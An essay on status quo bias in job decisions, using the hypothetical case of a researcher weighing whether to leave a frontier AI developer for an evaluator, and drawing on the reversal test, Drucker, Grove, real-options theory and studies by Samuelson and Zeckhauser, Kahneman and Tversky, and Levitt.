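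If Joan would have accepted 80% without objecting, the test ends there. Either she doesn't mind more capability work as much as she said, or she thinks the downsides of resisting would be too great.

If Joan would ask for the work back, the test gives no reason to cut her share. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar result for height. People might take growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, then have reason to stop once the cause of the fall had gone, because they see no benefit in being taller. But asking for the work back doesn't show that 60% is right, since Joan would also ask for it back if she were irrationally attached to that figure. The test can reveal such an attachment only if she defends her present share at one stage and then accepts whatever happens by default at the next.

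The poison comes and goes for no reason, but managers reorganise companies on purpose. If they raised Joan's share because a project urgently needed her, and lowered it when the project ended, 60% may be right today and 40% right afterwards. The models could also become far more dangerous over the two years. Joan can avoid both problems by imagining a reorganisation that lasts a month and has nothing to do with the work, such as one caused by a flood that closes an office.

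Gene therapy is also more permanent than an agreement with a manager. If Joan gave up some of her work because of a reorganisation, her manager would probably expect her to take it back when the reorganisation ended. She would then return to 60% by doing nothing, and the test would not work. So we have to suppose that her colleague likes the work and will keep it unless Joan asks for it.

By the time the reorganisation ends, the colleague has learned to do the work. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar difference in their story, where people would have had years to get used to the therapy. They doubt that it could matter enough to justify opposing enhancement, but the difference could easily matter for Joan. If her colleague would need six months of training, she might sensibly refuse to hand over the work today but leave it with him once he was trained. She would then know that 40% is better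 after the training, but would still have to decide whether the improvement is worth six months of training.

The most serious difficulty is that asking for the work back would be awkward. Joan complained about having too much capability work, and would now have to request more of it. She might keep quiet out of embarrassment, or because she tends to accept whatever happens if she does nothing. To remove both causes, her manager could send her a form with a box for 40% and a box for 60%, require her to tick one, and make clear that he doesn't mind which.

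She can also run the story in the other direction, with the reorganisation cutting her share to 40%. She permanently takes on an extra day of capability work to stay at 60%. When the company undoes the reorganisation, her share will rise to 80% unless she objects. If she would accept 40% in the first story and 80% in the second, her answers support a lower share and a higher one equally well. It is much more likely that she just doesn't like to intervene, so she should put little weight on either answer.

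### If the job disappeared

None of this settles whether Joan should take the evaluator's offer. To help decide that, she can use a separate check, which is to treat the alternative as the status quo. The EA Forum's entry, *Reversal test*, gives the example of an investor wondering whether to sell an asset, who asks whether she would buy it if she didn't own it. The *Rationality Checklist* from CFAR, which ran workshops on reasoning, gives an example about work. A programmer was deciding whether to move to Silicon Valley and look for a better-paid job. He asked himself whether, if he already lived there, he would take a $70,000 pay cut to live with his college friends in Santa Barbara, and decided he would not.

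Julia Galef, who co-founded CFAR, recommends a similar check in her book *The Scout Mindset*. Scott Alexander tries it on his own name in *Book Review*. He finds "Scott" boring and doubts he would switch to it from a name like "Menachem", but he thinks the trouble of changing is a good reason to keep his name.

The programmer had to imagine a rather different life, in which he lived in Silicon Valley, had friends there and was used to the salary. Joan can ask a question that requires her to imagine fewer changes. This question was made up for her case and is not an established test.

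Suppose the developer abolishes her post tomorrow and she loses nothing by it. Nobody thinks less of her, and she will receive her remaining shares on the original dates wherever she works. The evaluator's offer is still open. A month later the developer recreates the post on the same terms, and she can have either job by filling in the same short form. Which job would she choose?

If she would try to get her old job back, her preference for it can't come only from a reluctance to resign, because she now has to act to get either job. But she might still think of the old job as hers and want it back because losing it hurt. It would help to imagine that she has been away for a year and no longer misses it. Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, so she may stop missing the job sooner than she expects.

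If she would not try to get the old job back, she may be staying mainly because she is already there. But she may also be staying for the shares, which she would keep in the imagined layoff but lose by resigning. *Reasons for and against* mentions that vesting dates can keep people at a company longer than they would like. She should still count the shares in the real decision, though they are a much weaker reason to stay if her work is putting other people in danger.

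Joan might also feel relieved at the thought of a layoff. That could mean she has wanted to leave and can't bring herself to resign, or it could come from tiredness. 80,000 Hours lists stress among the drawbacks of these jobs, especially the stress of repeatedly assessing whether one's role is harmful. A layoff would end that stress whether or not the role was harmful.

Whichever form she chooses, she is relying on opinions she acquired partly at the developer. *Reasons for and against* predicts that people's views will move towards those of the people around them, and tentatively suggests that the typical employee of a frontier developer is less afraid of future systems than a newcomer might be. It also accepts that the typical employee could be closer to the truth. But if Joan's colleagues have talked her out of a justified fear, she may sincerely want her old job back and still be wrong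 about what would be best. She could put the same question to a friend who shared her worries three years ago and has never worked for a developer.

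## What "Would you join today?" measures

Joan's imagined layoff takes some setting up, and most people who want to check their attachment to a job will ask a shorter question: "Would you join today if you were not already here?" Suppose Joan's answer is no. The danger worries her more than it did three years ago, and she can't face the interviews again or another year of learning how everything works. She may feel that her answer means she should resign. But the interviews and the year of learning are reasons only against joining, because she has already been through both and wouldn't have to repeat them if she stayed.

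### The question in management

Managers have asked the same question about businesses for decades. In *The Theory of the Business* (1994), the management writer Peter Drucker advised companies to review every product, service, policy and distribution channel every three years by asking, "If we were not in it already, would we be going into it now?" His later book *Management Challenges for the 21st Century* (1999) adds the phrase "knowing what we now know". Process Excellence Network's *3 Warning Signs You Should Abandon Success* traces the idea to a book Drucker published in 1964.

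According to the same article, Drucker put the question to Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, and then asked what he would do about it if the answer was no. Welch ordered the company to sell or close any business that was neither first nor second in its market. General Electric's market value rose more than 25-fold while he ran it, and he gave Drucker's questions some of the credit. That is weak evidence that they work, because much else happened to the company in those years. General Electric could also hope to be paid for a business it gave up, whereas Joan can't sell her job.

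In the 1999 book, Drucker says that managers who answer no should go straight to "What do we do now?" and not commission another study. He thinks this second question is harder and more controversial, and the answer is not always to get out. He writes that book publishers make about 60% of their sales and almost all their profits from titles more than a year or two old, but put their efforts into selling new ones. At one firm, a director asked whether they would handle the older titles the same way if they were starting now, and everyone said no. The firm kept the titles and set up a separate unit to sell them, and sales of those titles almost tripled within two years.

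The Drucker Institute's *Drucker's Enduring Questions* gives a stricter summary of his advice, in which anyone who answers no should act immediately to stop the activity. That would have been a bad rule for the publisher, which objected only to how it sold the old books. Joan may be in a similar position. If she were starting today, she might take the job but refuse to spend 60% of her time on capabilities. In that case, she should talk to her manager before she thinks about resigning.

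### Grove's new chief executive

Andrew Grove asked a different question when he was president of Intel, which then made memory chips. Tedlow (2005) quotes Grove's account in *The education of Andy Grove*. Intel had created the market for these chips, but Japanese firms had learned to make them too, and Intel's profits fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985. Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore replied at once that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why he and Moore shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

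Drucker asks managers to imagine that they don't have the business, but Grove imagined that Intel still had it, under different managers. His new chief executive would inherit the factories and the staff, and would have to consider the losses and layoffs that closing the memory business would bring. In 1986 Intel lost more than $180 million and fired about 8,000 people. The newcomer would lack only Grove's and Moore's attachment to the product that had made Intel well known. Grove's question is therefore closer to "Should we leave?", while Drucker's is closer to "Should we join?"

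Joan can adapt Grove's question to her own case by asking what a stranger would do if they woke up tomorrow in her job, with her skills, her unvested shares and her offer from the evaluator. The stranger would also forfeit the shares by leaving, but would not care that Joan had spent three years there or had told her friends it was the right decision. However, the stranger wouldn't miss Joan's colleagues, as she would. Newcomers also have biases of their own, and a new chief executive, for example, may want to change something just to make a mark.

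Even after he knew the answer, Grove struggled to act on it. He found it hard to tell people about the decision without equivocating, and one of his managers persuaded him to keep paying for research on a product that both men knew Intel had no plans to sell.

### How it differs from the reversal test

The reversal test reverses a change, while the join-today question keeps the same two options and has the person imagine that they aren't already in one of them. This makes it suitable for a choice between two jobs, such as Joan's.

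Someone who fails the reversal test has rejected two changes and can't say why, whereas someone who would not join today but intends to stay has given two answers that seem to conflict. She has to find out whether the drawbacks of changing jobs explain the difference. If they don't, she has reason to suspect bias, but she won't know which bias. Asking whether she would join today removes the default of staying, her three years of effort and the need to write a resignation letter all at once, and any of them could have been keeping her there.

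### Joining, staying and leaving

Let *V* be the forward value of Joan's job at the developer, meaning how much better it is, from now on, than her best alternative, the evaluator's job, before any cost of moving. *V* is negative if the evaluator's job is better. Let *J* be the cost of joining the developer from outside, and *L* the cost of leaving it. (This *L* is unrelated to the one in the example about loss aversion.) Both are switching costs, which arise only from moving. All three use the same scale of invented points.

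Someone already settled at the evaluator should join the developer if *V* is greater than *J*. Joan should leave the developer if *V* is less than −*L*, because only then does she gain more from moving than she loses by it. If *V* is between −*L* and *J*, both should stay where they are, so they can be right to choose different jobs even if they agree about everything good and bad in both.

Suppose *J* is 3 and *L* is 4. If *V* is 1, the developer's job is slightly better, so Joan should stay, but the outsider should not join because they would give up 3 to gain 1. If *V* is −2, the evaluator's job is better, so the outsider has no reason to move. Joan should still stay, because she would give up 4 to gain 2. If *V* is −6, she should leave, because she would give up 4 to gain 6.

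Joan would say no to joining today in all three cases, but she should leave in only one. A no shows only that *V* is below 3. It doesn't show whether the developer's job is better than the evaluator's, let alone whether it is bad enough to leave. A yes is much more informative, because it shows that *V* is above 3 and that she should stay, whatever she would lose by leaving. If she were about to resign after a bad week but found that she would gladly join today, she would have good reason to stay.

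A yes is weaker evidence for staying if joining comes with a reward. If the developer offers new recruits a signing bonus worth 5 points, the cost of joining becomes 3 − 5 = −2, and an outsider should accept even a job 1 point worse than her current one. Joan won't receive that bonus, so she should leave it out when she imagines joining.

She also has to count *V* over the whole time she would otherwise stay. Suppose the job is 1 point a year worse than the evaluator's, and she would lose 4 points by leaving. If she looks only at the coming year, she stays, because losing 1 point is better than losing 4. If she makes the same comparison every year, after ten years she has lost 10 points to avoid losing 4. If she expects to stay for ten years, *V* is −10 and she should leave now.

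Delay can still make sense if she will soon lose less by leaving. If some of her shares vest in a year and *L* drops from 4 to 1, she loses 1 point by staying for that year and saves 3. She should then leave on the vesting date rather than wait for the next one.

### Whose costs count

Several people may bear the losses from leaving. Suppose that 3 of Joan's 4 points are private: the shares she would forfeit, the upheaval, and missing her colleagues at first. The other point is a loss to everyone else, because her safety project would stall while somebody learned to run it. Suppose also that the two jobs would be equally good for Joan once she had settled in, so that *V* is entirely about other people. Otherwise she would have to take the private part out of *V* as well, because she can't fairly ignore the shares she would lose by leaving and still count the better salary she would earn by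 staying.

Without the private costs, *L* is 1. Joan should still stay if *V* is 1 and still leave if it is −6. But if *V* is −2, leaving now brings a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, so the verdict changes from staying to leaving. In that case, other people would gain more from her move than they would lose, but less than they and Joan would lose together.

Someone who thinks everybody's welfare matters equally would count Joan's own losses, because she is one of the people affected and her 3 points matter as much as anyone's. But the points were chosen for convenience, and the real proportions could be very different. Suppose that by staying at the developer, she raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that is eight deaths on average, and few people would weigh some shares and a few difficult months against eight deaths.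 If she lowered the chance by the same amount, any private advantage of leaving would count for just as little. On this view, her own losses matter in principle but would rarely decide whether she should stay. The harder problem is that nobody can measure an effect that small, and Joan may not even know whether she is raising the chance or lowering it.

Most people think morality allows them to give some extra weight to their own interests. They may take a holiday, for example, instead of giving the money to famine relief. They are much less forgiving when someone protects her own interests by harming others. A factory owner whose chimney poisons the neighbours can't excuse it by saying that buying a filter would hurt her more than the poison hurts them.

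*V* only compares two jobs, so it doesn't show whether Joan's current work is harmful. It is −2 if her work at the developer does 2 points of harm and the evaluator's work does nothing, but also if her current work is harmless and the evaluator's would do 2 points of good. If she is doing harm, her private costs are a poor excuse, because she is making other people bear a risk to spare herself some trouble. If her work is harmless, most people would say she is entitled to refuse to give up 3 points so that others can have 2.

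Joan could also give her own costs partial weight. Let *w* be the weight of a point that falls on her relative to one that falls on somebody else. The cost of leaving is then 1 + 3*w*, so when *V* is −2 she should leave if 1 + 3*w* is less than 2, which means *w* is less than one third. She only has to decide whether her own costs deserve more or less than a third of the weight of other people's, which doesn't require an exact theory of how much people may favour themselves.

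Joan would be wise to write down her personal losses from leaving separately in any case, because she is the one estimating them and a high estimate lets her avoid an unpleasant decision. She can also reduce some of them in advance. 80,000 Hours advises people in these jobs to avoid financial or psychological situations that would make it very hard to switch, and suggests saving enough to live on for at least six to twelve months. With that much saved, Joan could resign before finding another job, and losing the shares would hurt less.

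### Waiting for better information

So far *V* has been a known number. Joan is in fact unsure of it, and by waiting she might learn more.

Companies in a similar position are slow to enter or leave a business. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms do not invest until the price of a product is substantially above its long-run average cost. Once they are in a business, they stay for long periods while losing money, and the price can fall well below the day-to-day cost of production before they leave. Dixit describes a newer theory in which this behavior can be rational, even though it looks like status quo bias.

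The theory compares these decisions to financial options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later. Similarly, a firm outside a market has the option of entering it, and a firm inside has the option of leaving. If the firm acts now and can't recover the cost, it gives up the chance to decide later, when it will know more. So it should act only when the immediate benefit is large enough to cover both the cost of acting and the loss of that chance. In Dixit's model, a firm enters when the market price rises to a high trigger price and leaves when it falls to a low one. The gap between the two trigger prices is wider than the costs of entering and leaving alone would make it, and it can be considerable even when those costs are small.

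In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. There is no particular reason the same ratio should hold for jobs, but if it did, an outsider who faced a joining cost of 3 would wait until *V* reached 6. An invented example shows how waiting can help Joan.

Suppose the developer will decide in six months whether to adopt a much stricter safety policy, and Joan thinks the chances are even. She will lose 1 point by staying until then. After that, the job will be 4 points better than the evaluator's if the company adopts the policy and 12 points worse if it doesn't. The average of 4 and −12 is −4, and subtracting the point for the first six months makes *V* −5. She would lose only 4 points by leaving, so on the simple rule she should leave now.

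If she leaves now, her score is −4. If she stays whatever the company decides, it is −5. If she waits for the decision and leaves only if it goes the wrong way, it is −1. She loses 1 point over the six months, then either gains 4 by staying or loses 4 by leaving, which average to zero. Waiting is therefore 3 points better than leaving now.

An outsider can have the same reason to delay joining. Suppose the job would be worth 1 point to him over the next six months, and after that either 12 or −4 with equal probability, so that *V* is 5. Joining takes 3 points off his total, so his expected score is 2 if he joins now. If he waits six months and joins only after good news, he has an even chance of scoring 12 − 3 = 9 and otherwise scores 0, so his expected score is 4.5. Uncertainty therefore widens the gap at both ends, since Joan should stay even though *V* is below −*L*, and the outsider should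 wait even though *V* is above *J*.

Waiting helps Joan only if she would really leave after bad news. If she would find a reason to stay even then, waiting amounts to staying and scores −5. The loss from waiting also has to be small. If her next six months of work would subtract 5 points instead of 1, waiting would score −5 and she should leave immediately. A firm that waits usually bears the losses itself, whereas much of the loss from Joan's delay might fall on other people. And if a catastrophe happened during those six months, she could not undo her part in it.

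The difficulty of returning is another reason for caution about leaving. The score of −4 for leaving now assumes that Joan can never return. If she could return once the company had adopted the policy, rejoining would take the usual 3 points off her score and add 4, a net gain of 1. An even chance of that gain would raise her score for leaving now to −3.5. 80,000 Hours warns that jobs at leading AI companies can be extremely competitive to enter, and *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that many more people want to join their safety teams than the teams can hire. Joan's experience would help her application, but a public resignation might not.

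The job at the evaluator could be just as hard to get later. If the offer expires on Friday, Joan gives up an option by staying, and she can't assume she'd get another offer in six months. Before she does any of these sums, she should ask the evaluator how long it will hold the offer open.

Uncertainty can sometimes favour leaving, even in economic models of firms. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds 1999) models a company that is unsure both whether a research project will succeed and how much a success would be worth. As in Dixit's 1989 model, the company should be slow to start. But it can sometimes be right to drop the project quickly as its prospects worsen, even while it still expects a profit. So if Joan defends staying on the grounds that the future is uncertain, she should be able to say what she expects to learn, roughly when, and what she would do about it.

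### What to hold fixed

When Joan imagines that she doesn't have her job, she should set aside only the fact that it is already hers and keep everything that will affect the two jobs from now on.

She should answer using what she knows now, including the results of safety tests and how her managers behaved when a deadline was close. If she imagines the offer as it looked three years ago, she is asking whether she was right to join, and she may have been right to take a job that she should now leave. Attitudes she has picked up from colleagues are harder to deal with. She could list the facts that have made her more or less worried since she joined, and ask whether they would have persuaded her then.

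80,000 Hours thinks that for someone early in her career, the biggest effect of working at a leading AI company is probably the *career capital* she gains, meaning skills, connections and credentials that help her later. Joan has already gained much of this and would also keep it if she moved to the evaluator. If she pictures herself as she was when she joined, she will overestimate how much more she would gain by staying.

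She must also imagine being offered the role she has now. The developer may be advertising jobs that consist entirely of capability work, or junior jobs in which she would have little say. She might refuse all of them, but she isn't deciding whether to take those jobs. If her own role is about to change, she should imagine the changed role.

The alternative has to be the best one Joan could actually get. Almost any job looks worse than an imaginary institute with unlimited computing power and no politics, and better than unemployment. Joan's alternative is the evaluator's offer, with its salary, colleagues and projects, unless she could get something better.

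The easiest things to get wrong are her colleagues' trust in her and her knowledge of what they are working on, because a newcomer would have neither. Suppose *V* is 1 and the whole joining cost of 3 comes from the slow first year in which a newcomer earns that trust and gains that knowledge. If Joan imagines arriving as a stranger, the job seems worth 1 − 3 = −2. But she won't have to repeat that year. If she mistakes −2 for the forward value and the leaving cost is only 1, she will leave a job that is better than its alternative.

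She can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the company is about to break up her team and move her to another office, where nobody knows her and the projects are unfamiliar, so she will have a slow first year even if she stays. The forward value of her job is then −2, but she will put it at 1 if she imagines that she still has her old standing. She makes the same mistake if she wrongly believes that her colleagues trust her. To check, she could look for a recent decision that they changed because of something she said.

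She should count her context and trust only once. If she includes them in the value of the job and also counts their loss against leaving, she makes staying look 3 points better than it is. The time she would need to settle in at the evaluator is separate, and she should count it against leaving.

### A more careful question

The answer to "Would you join today?" depends on both the value of the job and the burden of getting it, but not on the burden of leaving. Joan's imagined layoff came closer to isolating *V*, but she would have been choosing between returning to a job she knew and starting at the evaluator as a newcomer, which still slightly favoured the developer.

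To find the sign of *V*, she can imagine that she has settled into both jobs and has to give one up:

> "You are settled in two jobs and can keep only one. The first is your present role, as it will be from tomorrow. The second is the best other job you could really get. You have your current knowledge and skills. In each job, your colleagues trust you as much as they would after you had worked there a while. Whichever job you keep, you will receive the shares you have already been promised. Which job would be better from tomorrow on, and by how much?"

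If she would keep her present role, *V* is positive and she has no need to work out what leaving would cost, unless somebody is offering to pay her to go. If she would keep the other job, she should write down roughly how much better it is before she goes on:

> "In your real position, what losses and burdens would moving from the first job to the second cause, counting each once? Who would bear each one?"

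The order matters because someone who begins with the shares and the difficult conversation with her manager may come to see the job itself more favorably. Joan should answer both parts twice, once about what is best for her and once about what is best for everyone. If she accepts a moral rule against helping to build these models, she shouldn't treat it as one more disadvantage to be weighed.

She can give a range if she can't give a number. Suppose the job at the evaluator is 1 to 3 points better. If she would lose 4 points by leaving, staying is better anywhere in that range. If she would lose only 2, the answer depends on where in the range the job falls, and it would be worth finding out more about the evaluator before she replies to its offer.

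## Evidence that people favour the job they already have

Researchers can't assign real careers at random, so to test whether holding a job makes people favour it, they have used imaginary jobs and, in one case, asked people to let a coin toss decide whether they quit.

### Four teaching jobs

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question was about teaching jobs at colleges that differed in location, prestige, salary and the chance of tenure (a permanent post). Each student saw one of two versions. In the neutral version, the student has just finished a graduate degree and has an offer from each college. In the status quo version, the student already works at one of the colleges and the others have approached her.

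Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave some students only two colleges to choose from. Among students who had no job yet, 74% preferred the east-coast college to the west-coast one. Of those assigned a job at the east-coast college, 80% stayed, but so did 79% of those assigned a job at the west-coast college, which only 26% of the students with no job had picked. About four in five students kept whichever job they had been given, which is how Joan would behave if she gave losses twice the weight of gains.

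These groups were small, with 20 to 38 students in each, and the result was much weaker for a second pair of colleges. In that pair, 80% chose the more popular college when they already worked there and 68% chose it when they worked at the other one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When students chose among four colleges, 44 of the 134 who already had a job kept it. If they had chosen at the same rates as the students with no job, about 26 would have kept it. Having the job clearly made a difference, but two-thirds still moved, partly because many had started at a college that hardly anyone liked.

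Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six of their questions and found that the predicted share of people choosing an option when it is the status quo is 83% of the share who choose it in the neutral version, plus 17 percentage points. Making an option the status quo would therefore raise its predicted share from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to about 59%, but only from 90% to 92%.

If this pattern held for real jobs, the bias would matter most in jobs that few people would choose afresh. Suppose 100 people are in Joan's position and 90 of them would choose the developer if they had no job. About 92 would stay, nearly all of them on the merits. If only 10 would choose the developer, about 25 would stay, 15 of them only because they already worked there.

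Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American online workers after publishing their plans. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it found. Their version of the job question had 316 participants and produced a larger effect than the original. The odds of choosing a college were 1.8 to 4.9 times as high, depending on the college, for people who already worked there as for people who worked at another, though not every difference was statistically significant. Participants had to say which option was the status quo before they could answer, which may have drawn their attention to it.

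### Bias or the cost of moving

The replication also found evidence of the bias in a question about a safety budget and one about investments, but little in a question about the colour of a new car. In that question, a buyer has agreed to accept a red car and then learns that three cars in other colours have arrived. Xiao and colleagues point out that she can change her mind just by telling the dealer, and that she knows exactly what she will get. In the other questions, people could imagine drawbacks to switching that the descriptions did not rule out.

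In the job question, participants could have good reasons for staying that would produce the same kind of figures as a bias would. A new graduate will probably have to move house whichever offer she accepts, whereas an assistant professor can avoid moving by keeping her current job. Xiao and colleagues add that participants might assume they know more about their own college, including what their colleagues are like.

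Samuelson and Zeckhauser had heard this objection at seminars. They reworded four questions, including the ones about investments and cars but not the one about jobs, to make switching look cheaper. The answers did not change significantly.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to imagine running a small consulting firm and choosing between offices in an old building and a more convenient new one. If they moved, the landlord of the building they moved to would pay the moving costs. Students who started in the old building valued the move to the new one at about 10% of the rent. Students who started in the new building wanted about 22% off the rent to move to the old one. Without bias, the two figures should have been almost equal. If the new building was worth about 16% more, both groups behaved as though moving had a further cost of about 6% of the rent, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser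 attribute to the status quo. Some of this could be a week of disruption that the landlord wouldn't pay for, but it is more than a third of the value of the move.

They also studied real decisions, though about employees' benefits rather than their jobs. They compared the health plans chosen by new staff at Harvard with those held by longer-serving staff, and found a significant status quo bias. This is close to asking a whole workforce the join-today question, because the newcomers show what people choose when they have no plan to keep. A developer couldn't learn much from the same comparison of its employees, since all the new ones have just chosen to join.

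Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. In each group, about 60% ranked their own combination of price and reliability first out of six. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other group's level of reliability, with the price changed by 30% to reflect it. The customers with poor service may have learned to cope with power cuts, which Kahneman and colleagues accept they can't rule out. Someone who has spent three years in a stressful job may have adapted to it in the same way, and her preference for it would then be partly a preference for the life she has arranged around it.

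### The same two jobs from different starting points

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues recount an experiment that he and Amos Tversky published in 1991. Participants imagined that the part-time job they had been doing as part of their professional training was ending, and that they had to choose between two others. Job A offered limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute, while job D was moderately sociable and had a 60-minute commute.

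One group imagined that their old job had left them isolated for long stretches but was only 10 minutes away. The other group's old job had involved "much pleasant social interaction" and 80 minutes of commuting a day. In the first group 70% chose job A, but in the second only 33% did.

Both groups chose between the same two new jobs, and neither could go back to the old one. People used to a 10-minute commute saw the extra company as a gain and both new commutes as losses, and job D's commute was a much bigger loss than job A's. People used to good company saw the shorter commutes as gains, but both jobs were lonelier than their old one, especially job A. Each group gave more weight to what it was losing, so it leaned towards the job that was more like its old one.

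The experiment is nearly a reversal test, but Bostrom and Ord ask one person about moving in each direction from where she is now, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had two groups choose between the same two jobs after losing different ones. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 people in 100 would choose differently depending on which job they had just lost. Each person answered only once, so nobody had to explain an inconsistency, and the result doesn't show which group chose better. It may be partly reasonable for the old job to matter, since someone who moves from a friendly office to a quiet one may miss having people around more than someone who never had that.

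Participants all had to change jobs, so they could not have been trying to avoid a change or the need to act. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than the question about teaching jobs, but it shows only that people compare new jobs with their old one, not that they hold on to a job they could keep.

It also reveals a weakness in Joan's imagined layoff, because she will still compare the evaluator's job with the one she had. She is used to working with unreleased models every day, so the evaluator's more limited access looks like a loss. If she had spent the last three years at a university with no access at all, the same job would look like an improvement.

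Joan may not notice this if she only asks how good her present job is. Kahneman and colleagues report a study of 63 students, half of whom received a pen. The owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did. But when everyone had to choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the owners chose the pen and only 24% of the others did. Owning the pen seems mainly to have made it painful to give up. Similarly, Joan might describe her job fairly and still give too much weight to losing it.

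### Levitt's coin toss

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) studied people making real decisions. In January 2013, he opened a website for people who were struggling to decide. A visitor chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated her current happiness and estimated how likely she was to make the change. The site then tossed a simulated coin. If it came up heads, which for simplicity stands here for making the change, the site encouraged her to do so within two months. If it came up tails, the site asked her to leave things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed people two and six months after the toss. About 30% of them also named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

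Visitors made 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year. Whether to quit a job was the most popular of the questions Levitt classed as important, with 2,186 tosses.

Across all the questions, people whose coin landed heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to report a change after two months than people whose coin landed tails. The coin had less influence on important decisions, where 56% of people followed it. If everyone had ignored the coin, 50% would still have matched it by chance, so heads made an important change about 12 points more likely. Between 55% and 60% of people deciding whether to quit a job followed the coin.

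People who made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who didn't. But they may have had better opportunities, or been the sort of people who cope well with change. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, since only luck separated the two groups.

This comparison understates the effect of quitting, because most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed. Levitt corrected for this with the *instrumental-variable* method, which uses a random influence on a decision to estimate the effect of the decision. Suppose 42% of the people who got heads quit their jobs and 30% of those who got tails did. The coin then changed the decisions of 12% of people. Suppose also that the average happiness of the heads group is 6.24 and that of the tails group is 6.00. If the coin affected happiness only by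 changing decisions, that 12% must account for the whole difference of 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 0.12 gives 2, so quitting made those people two points happier on average. (These figures are invented.)

In Levitt's 2016 version, the method gives an average gain of 0.476 points out of ten after six months across all questions. All of it came from important decisions, for which the gain was about one standard deviation, or roughly two points. The estimate for quitting a job was also statistically significant, and Levitt describes it as very large. After two months, the gain from important changes was positive but could have been due to chance.

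In the journal version of the study, Levitt (2021) again concluded that people told to make an important change were happier six months later. He also reported that they were more satisfied with their decisions. In the publisher's announcement, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends change whenever you can't decide. In the full title of its article *Randomised experiment*, 80,000 Hours tells readers who are genuinely unsure whether to quit their job that they probably should.

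### How far to trust the result

Most of Levitt's participants came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his popular work on economics, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to let a coin help decide whether to leave a job or a partner. Levitt thinks the coin would influence a random sample of people much less. He is less sure that the unusual sample distorts the estimate of happiness, although people who use a coin-toss website might be worse than most at making decisions on their own.

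Many people did not answer the surveys. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. He used reports from participants' friends and relatives to check who was missing. Among participants reported to have followed the coin, about 86% had completed the two-month survey, compared with about 80% of those reported not to have followed it. The surveys therefore overstate how many people followed the coin. They could also overstate the benefit of quitting if people who quit on the coin's advice and regretted it were especially unlikely to reply. Levitt sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness estimates.

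The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. But someone who stays in her job after getting heads, the result that meant quitting, might spend the next six months wondering whether she should have left. That would lower the average happiness of the heads group and make quitting look less beneficial than it was. Someone who stays because of tails might resent having let a coin decide, which would make quitting look more beneficial than it was.

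Estimates for single questions are imprecise. If people who asked about their jobs answered at the same rate as everyone else, about 800 of them completed the six-month survey, and about 400 of those got heads. The coin changed the decisions of perhaps 10% to 20% of the 800. The estimate for quitting would then depend on some 40 to 80 people who quit because of heads and a similar number who stayed because of tails. A few unusually happy or unhappy people could change it a lot, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

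Even if quitting did make people much happier, those who hesitated may not have been biased. Levitt argues that people who are undecided should, on average, be equally happy whichever option they take. This holds only if their happiness after six months reflects everything they were weighing, including what they would lose by leaving. Suppose the evaluator's job is 4 points better than Joan's and she would lose 4 points by leaving, so she is undecided. If she leaves, most of the loss comes in the first few months and the benefit comes later. When surveyed after six months, she could therefore be happier than if she had stayed, even though she was right to think the options equally good.

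The two-month survey is some evidence against this explanation. If quitting left people much worse off at first, those who had just quit should have been less happy, and there is no sign that people who made important changes were. But that estimate is imprecise too, and happiness ratings may miss some losses, such as giving up shares that a person will badly miss in ten years but not in two months.

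Levitt found one clearer sign of inertia. Two months after the toss, fewer people had made the change than their estimates before the toss implied, though by six months the gap had disappeared. An employee who is sure she will resign by the end of the year might therefore do so, but later than she plans.

### What this means for someone at an AI developer

Levitt's result concerns people so close to undecided that a coin can sway them, so it doesn't directly apply to Joan, who would rather stay. If she became that undecided, it would give her some reason to expect to be happier if she left. Levitt's estimates, though again imprecise, also suggest that people with high incomes gain more from important changes than people with low incomes, which may be relevant to well-paid AI researchers. Many of his participants could probably have found another job like the one they left, whereas Joan might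 never get hers back.

He also measured only the happiness of the person who made the decision. Suppose two of Joan's colleagues are undecided about resigning. The first loves the job but fears that the work is helping to cause a catastrophe. The second is miserable but believes that her safety work protects people. The first might well be less happy after resigning and still be right to resign. The second already expects to be happier elsewhere, which fits Levitt's finding that people are happier after quitting. She is undecided because of what might happen to others if she left, and the experiment didn't measure that.

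Some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's other scenarios are more relevant to the moral question than the one about jobs, because they involve decisions on behalf of other people. In one, a commission divides a budget between making cars safer and making roads safer, and students chose from four ways to divide it. When there was no existing budget, 18% gave 70% of the money to car safety. When the commission was already dividing the money that way, 52% did. Xiao and colleagues found a stronger status quo bias in this scenario than in any other they repeated, including the one about jobs. People deciding how to protect others from harm therefore seem just as prone to the bias as people choosing for themselves.

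Another scenario resembles Joan's division of her time between capabilities and safety. A new water commissioner must divide 450,000 acre-feet of water between a town and the nearby farms during a drought. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in the last drought, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The previous allocations differed by 200,000 acre-feet and the new ones by about 50,000, so roughly a quarter of the difference carried over.

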